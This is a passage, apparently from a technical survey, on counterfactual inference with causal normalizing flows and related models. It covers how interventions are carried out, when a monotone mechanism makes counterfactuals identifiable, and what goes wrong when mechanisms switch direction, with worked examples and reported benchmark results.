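3. Run the flow from the noise (1, −2, 1) back to data, which gives (1, 0, 1).

This is the same counterfactual as before. The shortcut equation also gives the correct value, since 6·1 + 3·(−2) + 1 = 1. To estimate the intervention's effect on a population, the user draws many cases from the flow and applies the same steps to each.

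The new noise value depends on the parents, which exogenous noise normally must not do, but the method works because of this dependence. Setting u₂ = −2x₁ exactly cancels the influence of x₁ on x₂, so x₁ can no longer affect later variables through x₂. The other noise terms keep their values.

The method works with any of the designs, as long as the flow has separated the noise terms correctly and has the right causal dependencies. In a single data-to-noise layer with a graph mask, replacing the equation would work just as well. The method can only set a variable to a value that is possible under the original mechanism. For example, if a hospital's dosing rule never gives more than 100 mg, no noise value produces a dose of 200 mg.

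Earlier models handled this step less well. CAREFL has two procedures for interventions: a slow one that replaces the intervened variable's equation, and a fast one that changes its noise. The fast procedure computes the new noise as if all earlier variables were 0. In the chain, do(x₂ = 0) would then give u₂ = 0, so a case with x₁ = 1 would get x₂ = 2 instead of 0. Javaloy and colleagues point out that the fast procedure is correct only for variables without parents, and that CAREFL's code uses this procedure.

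VACA is a graph neural network, which passes information along the arrows of the causal graph in several rounds. It carries out an intervention by cutting the arrows into the changed variable in every round. Javaloy and colleagues show with an example that this can go wrong, because the network's intermediate values need not equal the variables themselves:

x₁ = u₁  
x₂ = x₁²u₂  
x₃ = 2x₁ + x₂/x₁ + x₂/x₁² + u₃

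A two-round network can represent this system exactly. For x₁ = 2 and u₃ = 0, setting x₂ to 4 should give x₃ = 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. Cutting the arrows in that network also replaces the intermediate value with 4, which gives x₃ = 12. Changing the noise to u₂ = 4/2² = 1 instead gives the correct value of 7.

### The 2023 experiments

Javaloy and colleagues tested the designs on a linear chain of four variables:

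x₁ = u₁  
x₂ = 5x₁ − u₂  
x₃ = −0.5x₂ − 1.5u₃  
x₄ = x₃ + u₄

They varied the direction of the flow, the number of layers and whether the mask used the order or the graph. They also tried adding a term to the training objective that penalizes dependencies the graph forbids. They trained each model on 20,000 cases and repeated every experiment five times.

As expected, noise-to-data flows with a graph mask failed when they had fewer layers than the three steps in the chain's only full path. Data-to-noise flows generally fit the distribution better and estimated average effects and counterfactuals more accurately. Among them, using the graph instead of the order clearly improved the estimates of average effects. The penalty helped the other designs but slowed training. It did not help the single data-to-noise layer, which has no forbidden dependencies to remove and performed best overall. An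 affine layer can represent this chain exactly, so the experiment isolates the effect of the dependencies and does not test flexibility.

A separate test on two other systems used a flow with Laplace noise, which has heavier tails than the true normal noise. The fit to the data got worse, but the errors in average effects and counterfactuals barely changed.

They then compared the single-layer causal flow with CAREFL and VACA on twelve simulated systems. They gave CAREFL the corrected procedure for interventions and tuned all three models with similar budgets. The table shows the counterfactual error (root mean square, lower is better) on four of the systems. In the two triangle systems, x₁ causes x₂ and both cause x₃.

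| System | Arrows present, out of those the order allows | Causal flow | CAREFL | VACA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine variables, nonlinear | 9 of 36 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| Chain of five, linear | 4 of 10 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 6.06 |
| Triangle, nonlinear | 3 of 3 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 4.19 |
| Triangle, linear | 3 of 3 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 7.22 |

The causal flow had a lower counterfactual error than CAREFL on ten systems, tied on one and did worse on the linear triangle. The two fit the observed data almost equally well, so a user who compared only the fit would have no reason to prefer either. On the nine-variable system, both had a divergence of 1.51 from the true distribution, but CAREFL's counterfactual error was eight times the causal flow's. On the other eleven systems, their divergences differed by at most 0.01.

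The five-variable chain suggests why. Its second variable is 10x₁ − u₂, so x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of about 0.995. The data therefore contain very little information about whether x₃ depends on x₂ or x₁, and a flow given only the order can split the effect between them while barely reducing the likelihood. An intervention on x₂ breaks the correlation and reveals this mistake, which the graph mask prevents. In a triangle every possible arrow is present, so the mask adds nothing, and the gaps between the two flows were small, with each sometimes doing better. But the mask may not be the only cause, since the best versions of CAREFL often had several layers.

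VACA fit the data much worse than either flow, with divergences from 3.8 to 53.7, and took about 300 times as long as the causal flow to train on the nine-variable system. Sanchez-Martin and colleagues had found in their own 2021 experiments that VACA was more accurate than CAREFL on complex systems. CAREFL's corrected intervention procedure may explain part of the reversal.

### Continuous flows that need only the order

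The flows so far consist of functions that must be monotone by design, which limits the choice of network. Le, Do and Tran (2025), in *Learning Structural Causal Models from Ordering*, presented at the AAAI conference, remove this limit by moving each variable gradually between its observed value and its noise. A network v gives the velocity at each moment:

dzᵢ/dt = v(zᵢ, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, t)

At t = 0, zᵢ is the observed value xᵢ, and at t = 1 it is the noise uᵢ. Abduction solves the equation from data to noise, and prediction solves it from noise to data. The method needs only a causal order, but a user who knows the graph can give the network each variable's parents instead of all the variables earlier in the order.

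The training algorithm draws an observed x, a random normal u and a time t, and takes the point (1 − t)x + tu on the straight line between x and u. It trains the network v to predict the velocity u − x from that point, without using the likelihood. Many lines with different velocities pass near any given point, so the network learns their average. Following these average velocities turns the data distribution into the noise distribution.

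Le and colleagues prove that the resulting map is monotone, although the network's architecture does not enforce this. If the velocity is continuous in time and does not change too abruptly with zᵢ, the equation has only one solution through each point. Two paths with the same earlier variables but different starting values of zᵢ therefore never meet, and the higher one stays above the lower one. An ordinary feed-forward network with finite weights and standard activation functions satisfies these conditions on the velocity. The identifiability theorem for causal normalizing flows then applies to this model too, so if the model matches the data distribution exactly, each recovered noise term is an invertible function of the true one.

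The flow has two versions. The *sequential* model recovers all the noise terms in parallel but generates the variables one at a time, and it carries out interventions by replacing an equation. The *parallel* model adds a second network that predicts the final values of all the variables at every step, so it can generate them simultaneously. This makes it approximate, because the velocity network receives these predictions instead of the actual earlier variables. The parallel model carries out interventions by changing the noise. Its running time stayed nearly constant as the number of variables rose from 5 to 50, while that of an earlier diffusion-based method grew in proportion.

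Le and colleagues compared both versions with causal normalizing flows and VACA on seven simulated systems. The table shows the mean squared counterfactual error, multiplied by 100, for five of them. "Non-additive" means that the noise is not simply added to a function of the parents.

| System | Sequential | Parallel | Causal flow, spline | Causal flow, affine | VACA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle, non-additive | 6.5 | 9.6 | 41.9 | 9.9 | 146.7 |
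| Simpson, four variables | 0.72 | 0.73 | 1.98 | 1.29 | 15.3 |
| Diamond, four variables | 0.04 | 0.03 | 16.1 | 197 | 60.6 |
| Y-shaped, non-additive | 28.6 | 29.7 | 37.3 | 30.3 | 32.5 |
| Nine variables | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.71 |

One of the new models had the lowest counterfactual error on six of the seven systems, but the size of the advantage varied a lot. On the Y-shaped system all the methods had large errors, and on the nine-variable system all except VACA had tiny ones. The affine flow's error on the diamond averaged 197 with a standard deviation of 438 over five runs, so a few bad runs probably account for most of that average.

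On the triangle, the spline flow matched the observed and interventional distributions better than the sequential model, but its counterfactual error was more than six times as large. The spline flow also had a larger counterfactual error than the affine flow on four of the seven systems, whereas Javaloy and colleagues had found splines more accurate on both systems where they compared the two.

Le and colleagues also tested the models on a real dataset introduced by Khemakhem and colleagues. It contains brain scans of epilepsy patients, taken at rest and while electrodes stimulated the cingulate gyrus. The models learned from the resting scans, then predicted activity in Heschl's gyrus, another brain region, during stimulation. The sequential model had a median error of 0.583, compared with 0.598 for CAREFL and 0.605 for a linear model. These gaps are smaller than the sequential model's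 standard deviation of 0.05. The task tests predictions under an intervention, not counterfactuals.

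## Why a monotone mechanism determines the counterfactual

Models that fit the data perfectly can still give different counterfactuals, because a model can relabel the noise differently for each value of the parents. When the outcome is a single number, one further assumption about the true mechanism removes this freedom. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual-Based Data Augmentation*, which is about learning treatment policies from limited medical records. They wanted to enlarge a dataset with the outcomes that the same patients would have had under other treatments, so they needed these outcomes to be the same whichever of the many models that fit equally well they used.

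### The assumptions

Let Y be the outcome, T its parents (including the treatment) and U its noise, so that Y = f(T, U). The theorem needs four assumptions:

1. The analyst knows the causal graph, and therefore which variables are the parents of Y.
2. There are no hidden common causes, so U is independent of T.
3. Y and U are single numbers.
4. The mechanism f is strictly monotone in U, in the same direction for every value of the parents.

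The outcome may increase with the noise for everyone or decrease with it for everyone, but the direction must be the same for treated and untreated patients. Lu and colleagues state the condition separately for each fixed value of the parents, but in their proof they assume that the mechanism is either increasing for all of those values or decreasing for all of them.

The third assumption is necessary because the proof uses percentiles, which require outcomes that can be ordered from low to high. In Lu and colleagues' main medical application, a patient's state consisted of 46 variables, so the theorem does not directly apply.

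The fourth assumption is that the outcome is monotone in the noise. Earlier results for yes-or-no treatments and outcomes assumed instead that the outcome was monotone in the treatment, for example that a drug never harms anyone. Lu and colleagues don't assume this, so their theorem allows a drug to help some patients and harm others.

Several familiar models satisfy the fourth assumption, including additive noise and location-scale models. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023) point out in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs* that the formula for the brightness of the handwritten digits in the experiment by Pawlowski and colleagues does too. A flow for a single number also satisfies it if it is composed only of increasing functions, as the usual designs are. In practice, we therefore still need to know whether the true mechanism is monotone, and we can't tell that from a good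 fit.

### The percentile formula

Write F(y | t) for the share of cases with parents t whose outcome is at most y. Suppose that f is increasing in the noise, and take a case with parents t, noise u and outcome y = f(t, u). Another case with the same parents has a lower outcome exactly when it has lower noise, so

F(y | t) = P( f(t, U) ≤ f(t, u) | T = t ) = P( U ≤ u | T = t ) = P( U ≤ u )

The second equality uses monotonicity and the third uses the independence of U and T. The case's percentile among cases with the same parents therefore equals the percentile of its noise in the whole population.

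Now change the parents to t′ and keep the noise at u. The same argument gives F(y′ | t′) = P(U ≤ u) for the counterfactual outcome y′. The two percentiles are equal, and solving for y′ gives

y′ = F⁻¹( F(y | t) | t′ )

where F⁻¹(p | t′) is the outcome at percentile p among cases with parents t′. The formula contains neither f nor the distribution of U. It uses only the distributions of outcomes at t and t′, which an analyst can estimate from data. Every model that satisfies the assumptions and fits the data must therefore give the same answer. If f is decreasing, a case at the 25th percentile of outcomes is at the 75th percentile of noise, but this holds at both t and t′, so the formula does not change.

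Under *rank preservation*, a case keeps its percentile when a cause changes. The *counterfactual map* from t to t′ takes y to y′. Many functions turn the distribution of outcomes under t into the distribution under t′, including one that reverses everyone's rank, but only one is increasing.

As an example, suppose that a lottery decides which workers get a place on a training course, and that everyone who wins a place attends. These are invented hourly wages a year later:

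| Percentile | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | $12 | $16 |
| 25th | $15 | $19 |
| 50th | $20 | $23 |
| 75th | $28 | $29 |
| 90th | $40 | $38 |

A worker who did not train and earns $15 is at the 25th percentile. The 25th percentile with training is $19, so training would have raised this worker's wage by $4. For a worker who earns $40 without training, it would have lowered the wage by $2.

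The linear chain gives the same answer as before. When x₂ is 3, x₃ is normal with mean 9 and standard deviation 1, so the observed value of 10 is at the 84th percentile. When x₂ is 0, the mean is 0 and the 84th percentile is 1.

With real data, the formula is only as accurate as the two estimated distributions. An error in the percentile matters most where outcomes are far apart. Among trained workers in the table, moving up one percentile point adds about 16 cents between the 25th and 50th percentiles, but 60 cents between the 75th and 90th. The data also have to include cases at t′. If no worker over 60 took the course, the wage distribution for trained workers over 60 is unknown, and a flow can only extrapolate.

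Lu and colleagues state that the theorem holds for both discrete and continuous variables, but strict monotonicity is a very restrictive assumption for discrete outcomes. Suppose that some patients recover and others do not, both with a drug and without it. If recovery is strictly monotone in the noise, the noise can have only two values, one for each outcome. Since the noise is independent of treatment, the same share of patients must then recover with and without the drug. These assumptions therefore rule out a drug that raises the recovery rate from 40% to 70%. To model such a drug, we have to let several noise values lead to the same outcome, and the counterfactual for a patient who did not recover is then a probability, as in the earlier example.

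### Why relabelled noise gives the same answer

The noise a flow recovers is usually not the true noise. The unexplained part of a worker's wage might come from skill, measured on some unknown scale, while the flow's noise is standard normal because its designer chose that distribution. A perfectly fitted increasing flow gives a worker at the 25th percentile a noise value of −0.67, since a quarter of the standard normal distribution lies below it.

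If the true mechanism is also increasing, the true noise u and the flow's noise û always have the same percentile in their own distributions. One is therefore a relabelling of the other:

û = g(u), where g(u) is the value in the flow's noise distribution with the same percentile as u

Because the parents do not appear in g, the relabelling cancels when the flow runs backwards at the old parents and forwards at the new ones, and the result is the true counterfactual. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove the converse. If two invertible mechanisms always produce the same counterfactuals, then a relabelling that is the same for all values of the parents turns the noise of one into the noise of the other. A flow therefore has to recover the noise only up to such a relabelling.

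Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman credit the theorem to Lu and colleagues but give a second proof. Its four steps show how the assumptions rule out relabellings that vary with the parents.

1. Take two increasing models that fit the data perfectly, and convert each model's noise to its percentile. This gives two numbers, z₁ and z₂, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.
2. For given parents t, both models are invertible, so z₂ is a function of z₁, written z₂ = s(z₁; t). This function is increasing because it combines increasing functions.
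3. Both percentiles are independent of the parents, so they are uniform for every t. By the change-of-variables formula, s must then have a slope of 1 everywhere, so it can only add a constant.
4. Any constant other than 0 would push some values outside the range from 0 to 1. Hence z₂ = z₁ for all parents.

If s could be decreasing, its slope could be −1, and z₂ = 1 − z₁ would fit equally well. A model could then use z₁ for untreated patients and 1 − z₁ for treated ones, so the mechanism has to be monotone in the same direction for all values of the parents.

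### Earlier work in econometrics

Economists used the same argument well before machine learning researchers did. In *Nonparametric Estimation of Nonadditive Random Functions*, Matzkin (2001) objected to writing down an economic relationship and then adding a random term as an afterthought. She wanted the term to represent something in the economic model itself, such as a shock to a firm's productivity or a difference in people's tastes. Such quantities rarely enter the equation additively.

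Matzkin therefore studies the model Y = m(X, ε), where ε is independent of X and m is strictly increasing in ε. She proves that the data determine m up to a strictly increasing relabelling of ε. She also shows that, for every x, m(x, e) is at the same quantile of the outcomes at x as e is in the noise distribution. Applying this at two values of x gives the percentile formula. She estimates the distributions by smoothing over nearby data points instead of training a neural network.

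She also offers a way to give the noise a concrete meaning. An analyst can pick a reference value of X and require that m(X, ε) = ε there. A case's noise is then the outcome it would have at that value. In the training example, if the reference is no training, each worker's noise is the wage they would earn without training.

*Identification and Estimation of Triangular Simultaneous Equations Models Without Additivity* (Imbens and Newey, 2009) also uses percentiles, but to correct for hidden common causes. Suppose ability affects both how long people study and how much they later earn, while randomly awarded scholarships affect earnings only through study. If years of study rise strictly with a single noise term, a person's percentile for years of study among people with the same scholarship equals their percentile for that noise. Comparing people with the same percentile then removes the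 bias from ability. This step works only if the noise in the equation for study is one-dimensional, as *Identification in Triangular Systems* explains.

In this approach, the equation for earnings can have any number of noise terms, so Imbens and Newey do not assume that people keep their rank in earnings. They identify average effects, quantile effects and the effects of policies, all of which describe populations. Predicting one person's earnings under a different education requires the stronger assumption that earnings themselves are monotone in a single noise term.

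### From one mechanism to a whole system

If every mechanism in a Markovian model satisfies the assumptions, we can apply the percentile formula to each variable in causal order, using the counterfactual values of its parents as t′. For models that represent the whole system with one flow, Javaloy and colleagues rely on a theorem by Xi and Bloem-Reddy about *triangular monotone maps*. In such a map, each output depends only on its own input and earlier ones, and rises with its own input. The earlier chain is an example:

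(u₁, u₂, u₃) ↦ (u₁, 2u₁ + u₂, 6u₁ + 3u₂ + u₃)

An autoregressive flow has this form by design. Suppose two triangular monotone maps, each with mutually independent noise terms, produce the same distribution of observed variables. By the theorem, their noise terms then differ only by a separate invertible relabelling of each term. The third noise term of a perfectly fitted flow therefore depends only on the true u₃.

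Javaloy and colleagues also show that a perfectly fitted flow must have the same causal dependencies as the true system, because relabelling each noise term separately cannot create or remove a dependency between variables. In the chain, the flow's formula for the third noise term uses x₃ and x₂ but not x₁, even if the user supplied only the causal order.

They assume that the function from noise to data is invertible and differentiable in both directions, that the graph has no loops, and that the noise terms are independent, but they do not list monotonicity as an assumption. They argue that any SCM of this kind can be rewritten as a triangular monotone map by replacing each mechanism with the quantile function of its variable given the parents. This rewriting preserves the distribution of the data, but it preserves the counterfactuals only if each original mechanism was already monotone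 in the same direction for all parent values.

When the parents vary continuously over an unbroken range, the other assumptions guarantee that the mechanism is monotone in the same direction for every parent value. Because the mechanism is invertible, two different noise values always produce different outcomes. As a parent changes smoothly, the gap between these outcomes also changes smoothly, so it cannot change sign without passing through zero. The order of the two outcomes therefore stays the same for every value of the parent. This argument fails for a yes-or-no treatment, which has no intermediate values. The outcome could increase with the noise for treated patients and decrease for untreated ones, so monotonicity is a separate assumption.

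Chen and Du give a more general account of what two models must have in common. In *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, Chen and Du (2025) define two SCMs as *exogenously isomorphic* if they share a causal order and each noise term uᵢ in the first has a translation hᵢ(uᵢ) into the second that meets three conditions:

- The translation is one-to-one, and every noise value in the second model is the translation of some value in the first.
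- The translated noise terms have the same joint distribution as the noise of the second model.
- Each mechanism of the second model, given the translated noise, produces the same value as the first model's mechanism for all values of the parents.

For example, one model might contain x₂ = 2x₁ + u₂, where u₂ is standard normal, and another x₂ = 2x₁ − 3w₂, where w₂ is normal with a standard deviation of 1/3. Setting w₂ = −u₂/3 translates the first model's noise into the second's. The noise terms have different distributions, and x₂ increases with u₂ and decreases with w₂, but after this translation both equations give the same x₂ for every value of x₁.

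Chen and Du prove that isomorphic models give the same answers to causal questions at all three of Pearl's levels. The proof follows the causal order. Once the noise is translated from one model to the other, the first variable has the same value in both. The second variable then has the same parent values in both models, so it also has the same value, and the argument repeats for each later variable. This still holds under an intervention, which puts the same constant into both models. Since the translated noise also has the same distribution as the second model's noise, all probabilities are equal.

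The result covers questions that compare several imagined situations, such as what share of patients would recover with either of two drugs alone but not with both together. Lu and colleagues had shown only that the counterfactual outcome of an observed case is identifiable. Isomorphism also requires less than recovering the true SCM, since the mechanisms and noise distributions can differ from the true ones.

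Chen and Du show that candidate models with single-number variables are all isomorphic if they are Markovian, have the same causal order, imply the same data distribution with positive density everywhere, and have mechanisms that are all monotone in their noise. Each mechanism must either increase with its noise for all parent values or decrease for all of them, but the direction can differ between variables. The result extends to variables with several components if each mechanism is triangular in a fixed order of those components. Chen and Du also show that location-scale models, causal normalizing flows and the continuous flows of Le and colleagues all belong to this class. A perfect fit with any of them gives the right counterfactuals if the true system also belongs to the class.

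### When rank preservation is believable

Suppose the patient with HIV who took only zidovudine had a higher immune cell count after 20 weeks than 30% of comparable patients on the same treatment. Rank preservation implies that if this patient had also taken didanosine, the count would have been higher than that of 30% of comparable patients on both drugs. "Comparable" means having the same values of all the other parents in the model, such as age and the cell count at the start of the trial. The choice of parents therefore affects the claim. A patient with a typical count for a 70-year-old may rank low among patients of all ages, and keeping the same rank within an age group does not imply keeping the same rank overall.

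In the training course example, rank preservation means that the course can narrow or widen the range of wages but doesn't change the wage order of comparable workers. This is plausible if their wages differ mainly because of one trait, such as general productivity, which raises pay with or without the course. It is much less plausible if the course teaches programming and success depends on a talent that made no difference in the old job. The noise then contains two traits whose importance changes with the treatment, and a low-paid worker with that talent could overtake many others.

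The monotonicity assumption is easier to defend in some engineered systems, where the noise stands for one physical quantity with a known effect. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues study video streaming, in which software chooses the quality of each few seconds of video. The download speed depends on this choice and on the unmeasured capacity of the slowest link in the network. At any chosen quality, more capacity means a faster download, so the mechanism is monotone. It is harder to defend the assumption that there are no hidden common causes, because network conditions affect both the software's choices and the download speed. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues therefore apply the theorem only to data from moments when the software chose the quality at random.

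Chance and measurement error make rank preservation harder to interpret. A patient's cell count may be low partly because of a laboratory error, and the percentile formula includes that error in the patient's rank. If a second blood sample from the same patient on the same day would give a different percentile, there is little reason to expect the first percentile to stay the same under another treatment.

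If rank preservation fails but the other assumptions hold, the model's estimate of the course's average effect is still correct. But its claim that the worker earning $40 would have lost $2 could be wrong, since that worker might have gained from the course while others lost.

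## When the true mechanism is not monotone

If the outcome rises with the noise for treated cases and falls with it for untreated ones, treatment reverses the ranking instead of preserving it. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman show with a very small example that the data can fit both possibilities equally well. A coin toss sets the treatment T to 0 or 1, and the noise u is uniform between 0 and 1. The outcome Y follows one of two mechanisms:

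| | T = 1 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift model | Y = u | Y = u − 1 |
| Mirror model | Y = u | Y = −u |

In both models, treated outcomes are uniform between 0 and 1 and untreated outcomes are uniform between −1 and 0, so the data look the same. But the models disagree about what Y would have been with treatment for an untreated case with Y = −0.2. In the shift model, the noise must be 0.8, so Y would have been 0.8, while in the mirror model both are 0.2. The case is at the 80th percentile of untreated outcomes. The shift model keeps it at that percentile among treated outcomes, and the mirror model moves it to the 20th.

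A randomised trial of T could not distinguish the models. Because u is independent of T in both, do(T = 1) and do(T = 0) produce the same outcome distributions as before, and the average effect of treatment is 1 either way. But in the shift model every case gains exactly 1, while in the mirror model the gain is 2u. That gain ranges from 0 to 2 and is largest for the cases with the lowest untreated outcomes. Even an infinitely large trial would not reveal this difference unless it also recorded other characteristics of the cases, which Braun and colleagues use to test such assumptions.

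### A direction that depends on the parents

Both models are invertible, meaning that for a given T, each value of Y comes from only one value of u. When the parents are fixed and the noise is a single number, a continuous invertible mechanism is monotone, because a curve that rose and then fell would take some values twice. Such a mechanism can violate the assumption behind the percentile formula only by rising with the noise for some parent values and falling for others.

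For a yes-or-no treatment, this leaves just two possible counterfactuals:

y′ = F⁻¹( F(y | t) | t′ ) if the direction stays the same  
y′ = F⁻¹( 1 − F(y | t) | t′ ) if the direction switches

In the training-course example, the worker who earns $15 without training is at the 25th percentile. With training, this worker would earn $19 if the direction stays the same and $29, the 75th percentile, if it switches. The worker who earns $40 without training would earn $38 if the direction stays the same and $16 if it switches. A worker with the median wage would earn $23 in both cases, so the choice of direction matters most for people far from the median.

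If the noise can have more than one dimension, there are many more possibilities. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, imagines a trial that assigns patients a random dose t between 0 and 10. The health outcome is normal with standard deviation 1 and mean m(t) = 10 · sin(πt/14). Alice receives a dose of 4 and has an outcome of 5, well below that dose's mean of 7.8. What would her outcome have been at a dose of 6, where the mean is 9.7? Three models that agree on the results of every possible trial of the dose give these answers:

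| Model | Alice's outcome at dose 6 |
|---|---|
| The noise adds to the mean at every dose | 6.9 |
| The noise adds to the mean below dose 5 and subtracts from it above | 12.6 |
| Each dose has its own noise, similar at nearby doses | Normal, with mean 8.0 and standard deviation 0.8 |

Under the additive model, raising the dose from 4 to 6 improves every patient's outcome by 1.9. If the direction switches at dose 5, the same change makes about one patient in six worse off.

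An analyst might reject the switch at dose 5 because individual outcomes jump there, even though their distribution changes smoothly. But this argument does not rule out the third model, in which each patient's outcome also varies smoothly with the dose.

De Lara regards the pairing of outcomes across doses as a choice, since no experiment can refute it, and proposes a method that separates this choice from what the data determine. The analyst first learns the increasing function that turns a standard normal variable into the outcome at each dose, then chooses how a patient's value of that variable changes with the dose. Keeping the value constant preserves the patient's rank, and reversing its sign reverses the rank. A monotone conditional flow with a normal base distribution learns the same function, so a user could keep a fitted flow and check how much its counterfactuals change under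 other choices.

### Mechanisms that are not invertible

If several noise values produce the same outcome, abduction cannot determine which of them occurred. Suppose u is uniform between −1 and 1, and the outcome is |u| without treatment and u with it. An untreated case with an outcome of 0.8 has noise of either 0.8 or −0.8, so its outcome with treatment would have been 0.8 or −0.8, with equal probability. A perfectly fitted monotone flow returns 0.6 instead, because it places the case at the 80th percentile of untreated outcomes and maps it to the 80th percentile of treated outcomes.

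*The Causal Round Trip* (2025) uses the term *representational error* for the gap between the true noise and the most plausible noise value that an ideal inverse could return. This gap does not shrink as the model improves, unlike errors from imperfect training or an inaccurate inversion algorithm.

*Partial Counterfactual Identification of Continuous Outcomes with a Curvature Sensitivity Model* (2023) gives a more general negative result. If the mechanism only has to be smooth and its noise can have any number of dimensions, neither observational nor experimental data identify counterfactuals, even with two variables and no hidden common causes. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman reach a similar conclusion by rotating two-dimensional noise. Their construction matters most for outcomes with several components.

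A mechanism that is not invertible can also do little or no harm to a flow's counterfactuals. Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Position*, a paper that calls for more rigorous tests on simulated data. They used a nonlinear system of three variables, each a function of its parents plus noise, and replaced the noise u with g(u), where g was either a line with a flat stretch or a sine wave. A causal normalizing flow had a counterfactual error of 0.127 on the original system, 0.083 to 0.132 with the flat stretch, and 0.060 to 0.085 with the sine wave.

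Two noise values with the same g(u) give the same outcome whatever the parents are, so the flow did not need to recover u here. An analyst can treat g(u) as the noise, and the mechanism is then increasing. The errors may have fallen partly because a sine wave stays between −1 and 1, which leaves less variation to predict. In the example with |u|, by contrast, the noise values 0.8 and −0.8 give the same outcome without treatment but different outcomes with it, so the counterfactual depends on which one occurred.

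### What the monotone rewriting changes

Javaloy and colleagues turn any SCM without loops into a monotone one by replacing each mechanism with a quantile function. For the mirror model, the result is the shift model, Y = q for T = 1 and Y = q − 1 for T = 0, where q is the outcome's percentile within its treatment group, written as a number between 0 and 1. The shift model fits the same data as the mirror model, but it changes the counterfactual for the untreated case with Y = −0.2 from 0.2 to 0.8.

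The new noise q equals u for treated cases and 1 − u for untreated ones. A perfectly fitted flow recovers q up to a relabelling that does not depend on the parents, but it does not recover u in this sense, because the relation between q and u changes with the treatment. The identifiability theorem for causal normalizing flows still holds, but for the rewritten system, whose counterfactuals can differ from those of the real system.

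*Transport for Conditional Sampling* (2026) avoids this problem by treating monotonicity as an assumption about the original mechanisms, beyond the triangular form that any SCM without loops has.

### The same flow on two matching systems

Poinsot and colleagues tested the consequences by training causal normalizing flows on two versions of a chain in which x₁ causes x₂ and x₂ causes x₃. In both versions, x₁ = u₁, x₃ = x₂ + u₃, and x₂ = u₂ when x₁ is at least 0. When x₁ is negative, x₂ is u₂ − 1 in the monotone version and −u₂ in the non-monotone version. The two versions produce the same data distribution if u₂ is distributed symmetrically around 1/2, for example uniformly between 0 and 1.

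In a second pair of chains, the mechanism for x₃ depended on the sign of x₂ in the same way. The table shows the root-mean-square counterfactual error, averaged over five training runs.

| Mechanisms that depend on a sign | Monotone version | Version that switches direction |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ only | 0.158 | 0.583 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 0.147 | 1.037 |

Poinsot and colleagues describe the flow as consistently defaulting to the monotone version. Each of its layers is increasing by design, so no setting of the weights can make it switch direction. Even a perfectly fitted flow would have made errors of this size. If u₂ is uniform, confusing u₂ with 1 − u₂ causes a root-mean-square error of 0.58 in x₂ whenever an intervention changes the sign of x₁.

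The five runs also agreed closely, with standard deviations of about 0.01 for every system in the table. They agreed because they all shared the same assumption, so their agreement is not evidence of reliability, though some users retrain a model several times and treat it that way.

This problem could easily go unnoticed in the usual benchmarks. Poinsot and colleagues point out that researchers mostly test causal methods on simulated data that satisfy the methods' assumptions, and that many of these simulations use additive noise. As De Lara notes, an additive mechanism always preserves ranks, so a simulation with additive noise cannot show what happens when ranks change.

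### Models that can switch direction

When a robot pushes an object, the same small disturbance can move the object in opposite directions depending on where the robot touches it. Tan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Counterfactual Identifiability Beyond Global Monotonicity*, therefore weaken the monotonicity condition. They keep a fixed causal order and require every mechanism to be invertible in its noise, but let the parents determine whether the output rises or falls as the noise increases. They call these models *non-monotone triangular SCMs*.

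Their remaining condition compares a model's mechanism f with the mechanism f′ of another model that fits the same data. Take a noise value u, compute the outcome with f, and convert that outcome back to noise with f′:

ψ(u) = f′⁻¹( f(u; pa); pa )

The condition requires ψ to be the same function for all values of the parents. The shift and mirror models fail it because ψ(u) is u when T = 1 and 1 − u when T = 0. Tan and colleagues prove that two invertible models with the same causal order and data distribution meet this condition exactly when they are exogenously isomorphic, in which case they agree on every counterfactual. Chen and Du had already proved essentially the same equivalence in 2025.

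The theorem describes when two models agree, but it does not show an analyst how to make them agree. By the paper's definition, a model belongs to the new class only if the condition holds between it and every model with the same order that fits the data. Tan and colleagues' own example of a switching mechanism is Y = sgn(X) · u, where u is standard normal and sgn(X) is 1 for positive X and −1 for negative X. They show that Y = u fits the same data but gives different counterfactuals, so their example does not belong to the class.

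If the noise is continuous, no mechanism with a parent that can vary meets the definition, not even a monotone one. Reversing the noise for some parent values always produces another invertible model that fits equally well.

The condition is useful only if the analyst first narrows down the candidate models, for example by specifying the parent values at which the direction switches. The counterfactual is then unique, because a case keeps its percentile when the direction stays the same and moves to the opposite percentile when the direction switches. This assumption is weaker than monotonicity, but the analyst still needs to justify it by something other than the fit to the data, such as the physics of the system.

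Sometimes a hidden variable determines whether the outcome increases or decreases with the noise u. Tan and colleagues give the example of a contact whose outcome is u if it sticks and −u if it slips. Suppose the probability of sticking is 50% under the observed push and 80% under a different one, and the contact sticks when a hidden number between 0 and 1 is below that probability. If the contact slipped, the hidden number was above 0.5, so there is a 60% chance that it would have stuck under the other push. The counterfactual is therefore u with probability 60% and −u with probability 40%. Because two noise terms determine a single outcome, the mechanism is not invertible and the new theorem does not cover it.

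Tan and colleagues also built a model called CausalInverter, in which each variable has the form

x = μ(pa) + s(pa) · q(u; pa)

Here q is an increasing flow and s is either 1 or −1, so the model can switch direction. The likelihood cannot determine s, because a flexible q can fit the data equally well with either sign. The sign has to come from other parts of the model's design, such as training penalties that discourage frequent switches and uneven stretching between parent values. For a matching pair like the shift and mirror models, any method that uses only the data must be wrong about at least one of the two.

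CausalInverter did much better than monotone models on simulated systems. In 160 runs with five variables, Tan and colleagues varied how often the mechanisms ran in their less common direction. The table shows the mean squared counterfactual error.

| Cases in the less common direction | Monotone triangular model | Flow that depends on the parents | CausalInverter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
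| 7% | 0.354 | 0.356 | 0.290 |
| 15% | 0.584 | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| 30% | 0.979 | 0.991 | 0.277 |
| 49% | 1.046 | 1.079 | 0.206 |

Even when only 7% of cases went in the less common direction, the monotone model's error was already a third of its maximum. CausalInverter helped little at 7% and was least accurate at 15%, perhaps because it had too few of the less common cases to learn from.

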